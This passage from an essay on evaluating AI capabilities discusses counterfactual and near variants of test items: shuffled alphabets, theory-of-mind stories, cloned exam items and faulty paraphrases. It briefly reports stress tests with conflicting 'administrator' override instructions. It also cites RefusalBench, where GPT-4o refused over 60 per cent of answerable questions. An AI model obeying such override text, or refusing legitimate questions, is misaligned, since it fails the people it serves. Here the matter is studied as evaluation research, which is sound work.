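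A model may also reach the right answer by a different procedure. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reused the addition prompt from Wu and colleagues and includes sample completions for 66 + 50 in base seven. In one method, the model converts the numbers to 48 and 35 in base ten, adds them to get 83, and converts the sum back to base seven to get 146. The answer is right, but the model has done ordinary decimal addition. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) breaks base-eight addition into the same three steps.

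Converting to base ten, adding, and converting back is as good as any other method for showing that a model can add numbers in base seven. But success by this method is weak evidence that the model has a general procedure for carrying, because it never had to carry at seven. Conversely, a model that can carry in any base might still fail because it tried to convert and made a mistake.

### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

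One letter-string analogy is "If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become?" Most people answer i j k m. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on many such puzzles, and argued that it had an emergent ability to reason by analogy. Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) challenged this with a made-up alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n. In this alphabet, moving the last letter of b f z t forward by one gives b f z n.

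Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this more systematically. They made 28 alphabets by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and made others from symbols such as punctuation marks. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, about 260 people got 75.4 per cent right, compared with 48.8 per cent for GPT-3 and 45.2 per cent for GPT-4. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became less familiar. The models mostly understood the alphabets. When asked, GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly, and it named the previous one correctly at least 97 per cent of the time.

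In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) attributed language models' errors on shuffled-alphabet puzzles to difficulty with counting, which is needed to work out each letter's position. When GPT-4 could write and run code, its accuracy rose to about the human level. GPT-4 alone scored 21.7 per cent, and the version with code scored 22.5 per cent when told not to use it, so the improvement came from running code. When asked how far apart two letters were, at distances of up to two places, GPT-4 was right only 10.8 per cent of the time.

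The results in Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2024 preprint both support and complicate this account. When allowed to use code, GPT-4 solved 70 of 120 puzzles (58 per cent, with a margin of error of about ±9 points). It missed nine of the ten puzzles that required extending a sequence by a letter two places on. In those nine it assumed a gap of one instead of using code to measure it, while in the tenth it measured the gap and answered correctly. That fits the counting explanation well, but GPT-4 also missed all 20 puzzles that required repairing a faulty sequence.

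The researchers judged that 16 of those 20 wrong answers followed a valid alternative rule. Suppose b f g h i becomes e f g h i, and the solver has to change h i r k l in the same way. The intended rule is to repair the alphabetical order, which gives h i j k l. "Replace the first letter with e" also fits the example and gives e i r k l.

In their reply to the preprint, Lewis and Mitchell deny that the puzzles require positions, because continuing a sequence only requires knowing which letter comes next, and GPT-4 had shown that it knew this. They add that arithmetic on positions goes against the purpose of these puzzles, which is to test abstract ideas such as "successor", and that code makes the puzzle familiar again by turning the letters into ordinary numbers. Webb and colleagues respond that people also solve new problems by recasting them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 wrote the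 code without being told to.

Difficulty with counting is a good explanation for failures on puzzles that depend on a gap of two places, but a weaker one where the solver needs only the next letter. It is also hard to apply to another of Lewis and Mitchell's tests, in which the solver fills the blank in a three-by-three grid of digits and does not have to count letters. When the blank moved from the bottom-right corner to a random position, people's accuracy rose from 71.5 to 77.1 per cent, while GPT-4's fell from 81.0 to 47.7 per cent. GPT-4 could locate the blank in all nine positions of a simple grid. Another auxiliary difficulty may explain the drop, since a model can fill a blank in the last cell by continuing the text.

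Recent results make it implausible that the best models are generally unable to solve such puzzles. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave each of five models 1,200 puzzles in the shuffled alphabet that Webb and colleagues had used. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on puzzles with gaps of one and two places.

| Model | Gap of one | Gap of two |
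|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

Four of the five models beat the people in the study by Webb and colleagues, who had scored 51.5 per cent with gaps of two. GLM-5.3's score halved when the gap grew, as one would expect of a model that has trouble counting. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, reports that counting remains a weakness even in reasoning models.

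Qwen3.8-27B shows a different pattern. With gaps of two, it solved only 3 per cent of the puzzles about repairing a sequence but averaged about 75 per cent on the other five kinds. Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer, so some answers they marked wrong may follow valid alternative rules, as with GPT-4. They also used a single shuffled alphabet, which had been public since 2023. Testing the models on a newly shuffled alphabet would show whether any of them had learned the public one.

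### The transparent bag

Similar arguments arose over *theory of mind*, the ability to keep track of what other people think. In a classic test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside. To pass, a child must understand that this person will expect chocolate.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered such stories slightly so that the right answer was reversed. In one version the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn and has no false belief. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 often passed the original test but failed the altered one. Ullman argued that evaluators should start out sceptical and give such failures more weight than a high average score. This is sensible when the successes all come from stories with the same plot, because a model that has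 learned the plot would pass them all.

Michal Kosinski, whose results Ullman had challenged, later tested models on 40 new false-belief stories, written by hand by a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Because the stories were new, the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. To solve a story, a model also had to get versions right in which the character's belief was true, which guards against answers based on a memorised plot.

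Neither result shows why models failed with the transparent bag. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the story one step at a time to test different explanations. Their results suggest that models often failed to make the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container also recognises what is in it. A model that tracks beliefs well could still fail for this reason, because it wouldn't infer that the person had any evidence of popcorn.

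Success is open to interpretation too. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined the internal components of two open models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They found components that respond when a representation differs from the current state of the world, including when the representation is an out-of-date photograph, which involves nobody's beliefs. So the models seem to solve false-belief stories at least partly with a general mechanism for detecting mismatches, though Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also have one specific to beliefs. A mismatch detector might help explain why models fail on Ullman's transparent-bag story, since the label is still wrong when the person can see inside. As far as these studies show, nobody has tested this on the models Ullman used.

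### Telling the explanations apart

A model that fails under a changed rule may have misread the instruction, lack an auxiliary skill such as counting, or lack the general skill under test. Each of these causes would produce a different pattern of results.

| Reason for failure | Comprehension check | Auxiliary skill tested alone | Main task with the auxiliary step supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | Fails | May pass | Usually fails |
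| Missing auxiliary skill | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Missing general skill | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The last column needs careful interpretation because the help may restore the usual rule. Suppose a model fails the base-eight pens problem but succeeds when the evaluator converts 15 to thirteen and offers to convert the answer back. Conversion may have been its only weakness, but a model that can calculate only in base ten would also succeed, since the evaluator has turned the problem into a base-ten one. Lewis and Mitchell object to code on similar grounds.

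A better aid removes the auxiliary work but keeps the unfamiliar rule. For the pens problem, the evaluator could supply tables of sums and products in base eight. For a shuffled alphabet, the prompt could list the letters that come one and two places after each letter. The model would no longer have to count, but would still have to find the rule and apply it in the shuffled alphabet. In the popcorn story, the evaluator could state that the person sees and recognises the popcorn, without saying what the person believes.

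A model can also fail a problem because of a slip, so the evaluator needs repeated completions. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 32 attempts at each arithmetic problem in bases seven and ten from eight reasoning models. Even when first-attempt accuracy was similar, the share of problems solved after many attempts could differ widely. If lucky guesses are rare, a model that eventually solves most of the problems probably has the skill but applies it unreliably.

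Even with these controls, the changed task may simply be harder. Wu and colleagues give the example of recalling a melody in a new key. A musician might remember the note in the original key and then transpose it, which adds a step. They did not test people on their eleven tasks, but expected that people could adapt to the new rules given enough time. But Lampinen and colleagues, in *PNAS Nexus*, found that people, like models, generally reason less accurately when rules are arbitrary or contradict what they believe.

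With human scores on both versions, the evaluator can compare the two losses:

excess loss = (model's usual score − model's changed score) − (people's usual score − people's changed score)

For the grids with a moved blank, GPT-4's excess loss is (81.0 − 47.7) − (71.5 − 77.1), or 38.9 points. The change made the task no harder for people, so general difficulty can't explain the model's loss. But on letter puzzles with three added complications, people averaged only 26.0 per cent and did badly even with the ordinary alphabet. When both people and models score near the bottom of the scale, an evaluator can learn very little from a small loss.

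A human baseline does not rule out the possibility that a model fails because it lacks an auxiliary skill. People can see at a glance that two letters are two places apart, so they may not notice that a puzzle involves counting. The comparison also depends on how much each side can think before answering. Lewis and Mitchell expected people to take 20 to 30 minutes over 14 puzzles, while their prompts had the GPT models answer without working through the problem first. GPT-5.4, which could reason before answering, solved 97 per cent of the puzzles with gaps of two, nearly twice the human score.

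## How near must a variant be to count?

A *near variant* is one on which success or failure bears on the capability claim under test. Suppose the claim is that a model can solve everyday word problems. If the model solves the pens problem in ordinary numbers but fails it in base eight, the failure has little bearing on that claim. A failure when someone types "boxs" for "boxes" does bear on it, because people often make typing errors. To decide whether a variant is near, an evaluator could check whether it changes few characters, has a similar meaning, has the same answer, can be solved by the same method, is equally difficult for people, or is likely to occur in actual use. Each of these standards includes some variants that shouldn't count or excludes some that should.

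### Characters, meaning and answers

Counting changed characters is cheap, and software gives the same result every time. Golsefid uses the formula

distance = 1 − 2M/T

where M is the number of characters in the stretches of text that both versions share, and T is the combined length of the two versions. Identical texts have a distance of 0, and texts with nothing in common have a distance of 1. For the pens family, the formula gives these distances from the original:

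| Version | Distance | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable ("some pens") | 0.03 | Point out the gap |
| Renumbered | 0.04 | 47 |
| Irrelevant clause | 0.10 | 31 |
| Paraphrase | 0.48 | 31 |

The two versions that change the right response are the closest to the original. The paraphrase, which has the same meaning, is more than ten times as far from the original as either. Wahle's *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2025) gives examples of the same problem. Deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the advice, but "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" mean the same thing without sharing a word.

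Similarity of meaning is a better standard for paraphrases, but it comes in degrees and depends on context. In one of Wahle's examples, "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" mean the same thing only if the club is a nightclub. Such small differences can change an answer. If Mia lends five pens to a friend instead of giving them away, she has 31 left in her boxes but still owns 36. A standard based on meaning also excludes the renumbered version, which is a different question, even though evaluators need that version to detect a memorised answer.

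Requiring the same answer excludes the renumbered version too, and it allows unrelated questions, such as how many days there are in January.

### Method, difficulty and use

Requiring the same method includes the renumbered version and excludes the January one. But whether two problems share a method depends on how finely the method is described. Both 12 × 3 − 5 and 4,817 × 396 − 5,208 are a multiplication followed by a subtraction, but a child could do the first multiplication by adding 12 three times, which would be impractical for the second. The standard also relies on the method the evaluator has in mind, which may not be the one the model uses. And it doesn't apply to the unanswerable version, which no method solves.

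Checking that people find two versions equally hard helps the evaluator rule out variants that are simply more difficult. But equally hard questions can test different capabilities. Nine in ten children of a certain age might solve the pens problem, and the same share might be able to name the capital of France. Difficulty also differs between people and models. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank in their digit grids, people did slightly better and GPT-4 did much worse.

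A company that wants to know how well a product will serve its customers would naturally judge variants by how likely they are to come up in use. A homework tutor will see many typing errors and almost no problems in base eight. For other claims, unlikely variants can be the most informative. Hardly anyone will ask about four boxes of 14 pens, but that version can show whether a model is calculating the answer or recalling it. Ordinary use is also a poor guide to harmful capabilities, because someone who wants to misuse a model may search for unusual wording that works.

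### Cloned items in educational testing

Long before language models existed, exam boards had to decide which versions of a question were equivalent. If candidates sit a test on different days, those who sit it early can pass the questions on. Test makers therefore *clone* items by turning a good question into a template and changing the names, numbers or setting to generate an *item family*. They call clones meant to be equivalent *isomorphs*, and distinguish them from versions they deliberately make easier or harder.

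A problem intended as a clone may not be equivalent to the original. The renumbered pens problem looks like an isomorph of the original, but its last step, 56 − 9, requires borrowing from the tens column, while the original's, 36 − 5, does not. Some children who can solve the original will get the clone wrong.

Test makers can measure such differences by giving the versions to many people and fitting a statistical model:

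log-odds of a right answer = person's ability − version's difficulty

version's difficulty = family average + version's own departure from it

The quantity of interest is τ, the standard deviation of those departures within a family. If τ is zero, the versions are interchangeable. Suppose a person would get a version of average difficulty right half the time. With τ at 0.1, their chance of success would lie between 45 and 55 per cent on about 95 per cent of the versions. With τ at 0.5, the range would be 27 to 73 per cent, and their result would depend heavily on which version they got.

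In the early 2000s, Isaac Bejar and colleagues tried out item families with the mathematics section of the GRE, the American graduate school entrance exam. They estimated one difficulty for each template and assigned it to every question generated from it. Candidates' scores on the resulting test agreed with their ordinary GRE scores about as well as scores from two sittings of the GRE agree with each other. In simulations, differences in difficulty within families made scores less precise but did not bias them.

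Failing to find a difference between two versions does not show that they are equally hard. Suppose 400 pupils take each version, and 80 per cent get the first right and 76 per cent the second. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 10 points, so the versions may be equally hard or may differ a lot. To test for equivalence, the test maker decides in advance how large a gap is tolerable, such as five points, and then checks whether the whole interval falls within that margin. This takes more data than most evaluators expect. If the true success rate is 80 per cent on both versions, a standard equivalence test needs about 1,100 pupils per version to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming that they differ by less than five points.

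An AI evaluation should use people to measure how hard each version of a prompt is. If two versions are equally hard for people and a model passes only one, the evaluator has found a weakness in the model. An evaluator who kept only versions that were equally hard for models would discard the differences that the family was meant to reveal.

### The closest case

Philosophers have a similar problem when they ask what makes it true that a glass would break if someone dropped it. Nobody has dropped it, so they have to consider possible situations in which someone does, and there are endlessly many. On the standard view, which owes much to David Lewis, the statement is true if the glass breaks in all the closest of these situations, meaning those most similar to the actual world. Kment, in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, explains that philosophers usually determine closeness by weighting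 different respects of similarity, and disputes the weights Lewis chose.

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, describes a simple recipe for building such a situation. History stays as it was until shortly before the change, the change causes no more disturbance than it requires, and events then follow the laws of nature. Lewis did not think the recipe could cover every case, since some suppositions, such as kangaroos having no tails, are not about any particular time. But it is good advice for writing a counterfactual variant. If Mia buys one box instead of three, "boxes" has to become "box" and the answer has to become 7, but the rest of the problem can stay the same.

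Even a minimal change can be ambiguous. In Lewis's example of Caesar in command in the Korean War, one can say that he would have used the atom bomb or catapults, depending on the context, but not both at once. Moving the pens problem to base eight is ambiguous in the same way. If the evaluator keeps the digits, the answer is still written 31. If the evaluator keeps the quantity, the prompt has to say "14", which means twelve in base eight, and the answer is written 37. Both are reasonable versions of the problem "in base eight".

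Closeness is much less useful for deciding whether a model has a capability, because the closest case to any item is the item itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* discusses a principle on which "if A were so, B would be so" is true whenever A and B are both true. Under this principle, if a model tries and succeeds once, even by luck, then it is true that the model would succeed if it tried. Lewis defended the principle only half-heartedly, and some philosophers have adopted versions of the similarity view without it.

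### A proportion of cases

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On Linking Dispositions and Conditionals*, argue that no single conditional can capture a disposition such as fragility. One of their examples is a sturdy concrete block that breaks only if it lands on one corner at exactly the right angle and with exactly the right force. If someone happened to be about to drop it in just that way, the closest case would be one in which it breaks, but the block is not fragile. Conversely, a crystal glass is still fragile if there is one peculiar way to drop it without breaking it. Their solution is to count cases:

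*An object is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if and only if it would respond that way in some suitable proportion of the cases in which the stimulus is present.*

An evaluator who follows this approach samples from a whole class of variants and does not judge the model's capability by a single success or failure. A model that fails one strange paraphrase out of hundreds still has the capability, just as a crystal glass is still fragile if it would survive one unusual drop. A model that passes only one of them lacks the capability, just as a concrete block is not fragile merely because one unusual drop would break it.

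Vetter objects in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* that "suitable" is too vague. A fragile glass might break in 70 per cent of the cases in which someone drops it, but in under 1 per cent of all the situations it could be in, because in most of those it is safely in a cupboard. The right threshold therefore depends on which cases one counts. Similarly, a required success rate of 95 per cent means little until the evaluator says which variants it covers.

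Vetter also asks how finely to divide the cases. A plate might have a 99 per cent chance of breaking however someone drops it. If a way of dropping it counts only when the plate would definitely break, none counts. We could instead count the ways that would probably break it, but then we would need one threshold for "probably" and another for how many such ways there must be. Vetter prefers to count individual outcomes because that takes only one threshold.

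An evaluator must likewise choose whether to count the prompts on which the model usually succeeds or pool all the completions. Pooling is simpler, as Vetter says, but only a count by prompt can distinguish prompts on which the model fails occasionally from those on which it always fails. Evaluators therefore have a reason to accept the extra step of setting a threshold for "usually".

### Who chooses the relevant cases?

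Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, holds that an agent has an ability if and only if the agent succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which the agent intends to do the thing. Jaster distinguishes this proportion from a track record, which covers only the attempts the agent has actually made. A track record is evidence of the proportion, but a lucky or unlucky run can make it misleading. Similarly, a benchmark score is evidence of how a model would do on variants nobody has run.

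Which situations are relevant depends on what the speaker holds fixed. Fred, a trained gymnast with a broken arm, can do a handstand if we hold fixed only his strength and balance, but he can't if we also hold fixed the broken arm. Both claims are true, and they answer different questions. Similarly, a model that usually relies on a calculator may be able to solve problems with large numbers if the evaluator holds the calculator fixed as part of the system, but not if the evaluator takes it away.

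On Jaster's view, the relevant cases depend on the context of the person making the claim. Anyone who claims that a model has a capability therefore has to say which conditions stay fixed and which may vary. A regulator and a developer could both say "the model can solve word problems" and have quite different sets of situations in mind.

Jaster discusses the philosopher John Greco's example of a baseball player, Jeter. Jeter's inability to hit baseballs with sand in his eyes does not count against his ability to hit them. But Jaster points out that if Jeter could do this and a teammate could not, Jeter would be the better hitter. So success in a remote case may count in an agent's favour without failure counting against it. An evaluator can likewise use very difficult variants to compare strong models without treating failure on them as evidence that a model lacks the basic capability.

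Counting situations also raises a mathematical problem. The length of Jaster's hair could vary continuously without affecting Jaster's ability to jump, so there are infinitely many situations in which Jaster tries to jump and infinitely many in which Jaster does, and a simple count gives no meaningful proportion. Jaster instead proposes measuring the size of regions of possible situations. This requires a measure of similarity suited to the purpose, which Jaster admits is difficult to find.

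Evaluators also deal with an unlimited supply of variants, and in practice the program that generates them determines how much weight each kind gets. Suppose an evaluator writes four paraphrases of the original by hand and adds a thousand renumbered versions in the original wording. A model that failed every paraphrase could still score above 99 per cent. Whoever sets up the generator therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, how relevant each kind of variant is.

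### Grading each kind of change

Golsefid's tests are meant to measure how much a prompt can be changed before a model fails. An AI system wrote variants at five requested levels of severity, and software then measured how much each text had actually changed. A variant requested at level three but measured at level two counted as level two.

The character formula sets the level for five of the seven kinds of change, with separate boundaries for each kind. For added instructions that conflict with the task, the level depends on how forceful they are, from a mild "perhaps" to a supposed administrator's order to override the question. For unanswerable questions, each of the five levels is a different reason why the question has no answer. At level one the question lacks essential information, at level three nobody can know the answer yet, and at level five the premise is impossible.

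A model breaks down at the lowest level where its accuracy falls below 80 per cent of its own accuracy on the original problems. None of the four models broke down at any level of paraphrasing or altered formatting. The table shows where they broke down on the other kinds of variant.

| Kind of change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and similar noise | Never | Never | Never | Level 2 |
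| Irrelevant sentences | Never | Never | Level 1 | Never |
| Padding | Never | Never | Level 3 | Never |
| Conflicting instructions | Level 5 | Level 5 | Level 2 | Level 4 |
| Unanswerable questions | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 5 |

Measuring variants by a single distance from the original would have hidden this pattern. GPT-4o-mini stays accurate on heavily paraphrased problems but breaks down at the lowest level of irrelevant sentences, while Phi4-mini handles irrelevant sentences but breaks down on noise. Averaging over the kinds of change is also misleading. The overall accuracy of o4-mini falls from 98 per cent on the originals to 65 per cent at level five, mainly because that level contains the impossible premises, but its accuracy on heavily paraphrased problems hardly falls.

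Level three for padding is not the same amount of change as level three for typing errors, because the boundaries differ, and for unanswerable questions a higher level does not mean a greater distance at all. The breaking points also depend on each model's score on the original problems. Phi4-mini got 72 per cent of them right, so it counts as breaking down only below 58 per cent, while the threshold for o4-mini is 78. A score of 70 would be a breakdown for o4-mini but not for Phi4-mini, which may partly explain why the weaker model seems to last longer on unanswerable questions.

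Golsefid also reports a score called Stability, which weights each test by its distance from the original, so a correct answer to a heavily rewritten problem raises the score more than a correct answer to a lightly edited one. This is nearly the reverse of looking at the closest case. Stability suits someone who wants to know how much change a model can tolerate, but the character formula would give our paraphrase of the pens problem about five times the weight of the version with the blue boxes, even though the blue-box version is more likely to expose a crude rule.

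### Comparing wording with layout at the same distance

If textual distance were a good measure of nearness, changes of the same size should affect a model about equally, whatever their kind. Zhang and Guo (2026) tested this in *AgentDiff* with ten models on two sets of maths problems and a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. They compared changes of wording (paraphrases and synonyms) with changes of presentation (reordered sentences, new formatting and an added irrelevant sentence). All the changes were meant to leave the answer the same.

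Zhang and Guo ran each model on each set of questions both with step-by-step reasoning and as an agent that alternates between reasoning and actions. With some extra runs to compare paraphrase generators, this gave 68 combinations. Wording changes tend to alter more characters than formatting changes, so they sorted the variants in each combination into ten bands by distance and kept equal numbers of both types in each band. They measured how often the model's answer differed from its own answer to the original question, whether or not the original answer was right.

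At matched distance, changes of wording altered the answer 19.7 percentage points more often than changes of presentation, and the gap was in the same direction in 64 of the 68 combinations. Three other measures of distance, based on shared words, similarity of meaning as rated by another model, and length, gave gaps of 18.9 to 20.9 points.

The size of the gap is doubtful, however. Without the Qwen models, the gap was 11.1 points, which implies an average of about 40 points for the 20 combinations that used them. A small Qwen model also wrote most of the rewordings, and a somewhat larger one checked that the meaning had not changed. If some of the rewordings were faulty, a model could change its answer because the question had changed. Fixed rules produced the changes in presentation, and they are much less likely to alter a question by mistake.

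Two further checks weaken the result. Zhang and Guo predicted that the gap would appear when capable models worked on manageable tasks. It averaged 13.0 points in the 12 such combinations from their original set, but only 1.1 points in four combinations with a new model. When a different AI judge regraded a sample of the decisions, the gap was positive in 20 of 36 combinations, barely more than half.

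Both explanations of the main result count against textual distance as a standard of nearness. If the rewordings kept their meaning, models respond very differently to changes of the same size. If many of them did not, some variants keep the meaning of the original question while others at the same distance change it. This objection fails only if there is no general gap. The results for the new model leave that possibility open, but the pens family gives other reasons to reject the standard.

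### Nearness for a stated claim

All of these standards are meant to define nearness independently of what the evaluator wants to find out. An evaluator can instead define nearness relative to the capability claim, just as Harding and Sharadin's test for attempts depends on which changes matter to the task. The table shows whether five versions of the pens problem count under three claims.

| Version | Can multiply and subtract | Can solve everyday word problems | Can spot unanswerable questions |
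|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 12 × 3 − 5?" | Yes | Failure only | No |
| 14 pens in a box, 4 boxes, 9 pens given away | Yes | Yes | As a control |
| 2 of the 3 boxes are blue | Success only | Yes | As a control |
| Mia gives away "some pens" | No | Only if the claim covers incomplete questions | Yes |
| Mia gives away 50 pens | Success only | Only if the claim covers impossible situations | Yes |

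Some variants provide evidence in only one direction. If a model can't work out 12 × 3 − 5, it will struggle with everyday word problems, but getting the answer right doesn't show that it can find the calculation in a story. With the blue boxes, the correct answer is evidence that the model can multiply and subtract. The wrong answer 34 is not much evidence that it can't, because 12 × 3 − 2 is 34 and the model only chose the wrong number to subtract.

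The last row shows that the same completion can succeed under one claim and fail under another. If Mia has 36 pens and gives away 50, a model that replies "−14" has multiplied and subtracted correctly but failed to flag that she can't give away pens she doesn't have. If it points out the problem and gives no number, it has correctly identified the question as unanswerable, but the evaluator learns nothing about its arithmetic.

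Under the third claim, answerable versions serve as controls to detect a model that objects to everything. They test only whether the model treats the question as answerable, so a reply of 34 to the problem with the blue boxes would pass.

The most serious objection to relative nearness is that it gives evaluators too much freedom. Suppose a developer claims that a model can solve everyday word problems and then finds that it fails when boxes are blue. The developer could say the claim covered only problems without unnecessary details. The developer could defend almost any claim by narrowing it this way after each failure, until it covered only the items the model had already passed. Vetter notes a similar danger with "suitable proportion", since the first answer that comes to mind about which proportion is suitable is whatever proportion makes the statement about the disposition true.

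Relative nearness also makes results harder to compare. Two companies could both report 95 per cent on "everyday word problems" even if only one had included typing errors. If both used a fixed rule, such as a maximum textual distance, a buyer would at least know that they had followed the same procedure.

But a fixed rule still requires someone to judge which measure and cut-off to use. A cut-off of 0.2 on the character formula, for example, would keep the version with "some pens" and reject the paraphrase. If two companies followed this rule, their scores would be comparable but would be a poor measure of performance on everyday word problems.

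A better protection against abuse is to write the claim before running the model, in enough detail that someone else could tell which variants count. For everyday word problems, the claim might specify two or three steps, whole numbers below 100, ordinary typing errors, at most one irrelevant fact and no missing information. The evaluator could then ask several people who have not seen any results to decide which variants in a sample fit the claim. If they often disagree, the claim is still too vague.

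Measured distance is useful once the evaluator has decided which kinds of change are relevant to the claim. Golsefid's levels, for example, let an evaluator say that a model handles light typing errors but not heavy ones, so a reader who expects heavy errors knows the claim doesn't cover them. Distance then describes how much of one kind of change the model can handle, and the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether a given level of typing errors is nearer to the original prompt than a given level of padding.

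An evaluator may still have good reason to narrow a claim after seeing the results, because the failures may reveal an unexpected limit. The evaluator then needs to test the narrower claim on new variants, just as they would need new questions to test a prompt chosen for its high score.

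## What should be done with variants that fail to count?

Deleting a variant that doesn't bear on the capability claim is often the wrong response. The evaluator may be able to correct the answer key, rewrite the text, accept a different kind of answer or report the result under another claim.

### Matching the treatment to the fault

The table gives six faulty attempts to write a variant of the pens problem, for a claim about everyday word problems with numbers below 100.

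| Fault | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | The renumbered version, with 49 as its key instead of 47 | Correct the key and rescore the answers already collected |
| Changed meaning | A "paraphrase" in which a friend gives Mia 5 pens | Restore the meaning and run it again, or keep it as a counterfactual variant with the answer 41 |
| Ambiguity | "Mia buys 3 boxes and gives away 2. How many are left?" | Reword it and run it again |
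| No answer | Mia gives away "some pens" | Count a reply that points out the gap as correct |
| Extra skill | Mia gives away √25 pens | Report it separately, or supply the extra step |
| Outside the claim | A box holds 4,817 pens and Mia buys 396 boxes | Report it under a separate claim |

Correcting a variant's answer key requires no new completions, but changing the variant's text requires new completions from every model, because rerunning only the models that failed could raise their scores but never lower them.

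In the ambiguous example, Mia may have given away two pens, which leaves 34, or two boxes, which leaves 12 pens or one box. An evaluator who can't run the item again could accept all three answers, though a guess would then be more likely to succeed. On the sequence-repair puzzles, accepting valid alternative rules would have turned 16 of GPT-4's 20 errors into successes.

An item that is clear to people may still be ambiguous to a model. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026), AI models answered questionnaires as simulated survey respondents. One personality item is just the phrase "Tell the truth", and respondents rate how well it describes them. In 478 of 512 requests, Gemma 4 31B's response contained a request for a phrase to rate instead of a rating, apparently because the model took the item as an instruction. The researchers left the item unchanged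 and reported no estimate for Gemma on that part of the questionnaire. To test whether Gemma can rate such phrases at all, an evaluator could put the words in quotation marks and rerun every model.

A variant with no answer is often worth keeping, but the prompt has to allow the model to say that there is no answer. *InfiniteScienceGym* (Bentham and Srikumar, 2026) pairs simulated research data with questions about them. Of the 500 questions in its evaluation, 139 have no answer, for example because no row of data meets the stated conditions. Every prompt tells the model to reply "not possible" in such cases. If the prompt instead said "Give only the number" and the evaluator discovers only after the run that a figure was missing, the models' numbers are poor evidence that they overlooked the gap, because the prompt allowed no other reply. The item needs a new run with a neutral instruction.

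A test of refusal also needs answerable questions as controls. In *RefusalBench* (2025), Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues altered answerable questions so that refusing became the right response. On one of their two test sets, GPT-4o missed only 4.3 per cent of the cases that called for a refusal, but it also refused more than 60 per cent of the questions it should have answered.

Removing an item makes sense when nobody can establish the right answer, or when repairing it would take more work than writing a new one. Kelly and colleagues removed a whole family if its original prompt or at least two of its variants were faulty. If only one variant was faulty, they removed just that variant. A faulty original does more damage because the evaluator has nothing sound to compare the variants with.

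### How often are variants invalid?

Early attempts to rewrite test items automatically spoiled many of them. In 2020, John Morris and colleagues examined two methods that swap words for synonyms until a model changes its answer. The new texts often failed to keep the original meaning, and 38 per cent contained new grammatical errors. When the researchers tightened the methods to match people's judgements of meaning and grammar, the rate at which they changed the model's answer fell by more than 70 percentage points. AdvGLUE, a 2021 benchmark, was built with 14 such methods, and about 90 per cent of the examples they generated either changed the meaning or misled human annotators too. These failures are predictable when a method searches for any edit that changes a model's answer, because an edit that changes the meaning often should change the answer.

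Models that paraphrase without trying to cause errors do better, but they vary widely. Bentham and Srikumar had three models turn stiff, template-based questions into natural ones, then checked 50 rewrites from each by hand. The table shows the percentage that passed each check and the accuracy of two stronger models on the full set of rewritten questions.

| Who reworded the questions | Same meaning | Unambiguous | Fluent | GPT-5.4's accuracy | Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy |
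|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (template wording) | – | – | – | 49.2 | 43.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96 | 98 | 100 | 48.0 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78 | 80 | 94 | 43.0 | 28.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 68 | 96 | 39.1 | 27.8 |

Nearly all the rewrites were fluent, so checking only whether they sounded natural would have missed most of the faults. One template question covered experiments in which an oscillation died out within 269.3 seconds, but Qwen's version covered those in which it had "not yet died out" by then. Another covered samples with an acidity of 4, 5 or 6. Gemma wrote that the acidity "ranged from 4.0 to 6.0", which would include 4.5.

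Faulty rewrites could explain all of Claude Opus 4.6's 16-point loss on Gemma's versions. If the model kept its 43.7 per cent accuracy on the 62 per cent of questions that still meant the same, and got all the others wrong, it would score 27.1 per cent, close to the 27.8 observed. Assuming it got all the others wrong is too harsh, since a model will get some altered questions right, and the 62 per cent has a margin of error of about ±13 points. Still, an evaluator who skipped the audit would have attributed the whole loss to the model's sensitivity to wording. On GPT-OSS's rewrites, which had far fewer faults, the loss was 1.8 points.

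Faults also survive careful screening. Muhamed and colleagues kept an altered question only if several checking models all approved it. A human expert then read 180 questions from each of their two test sets and passed 93.1 per cent of the questions from one set and 88.3 per cent from the other.

### What each kind of check misses

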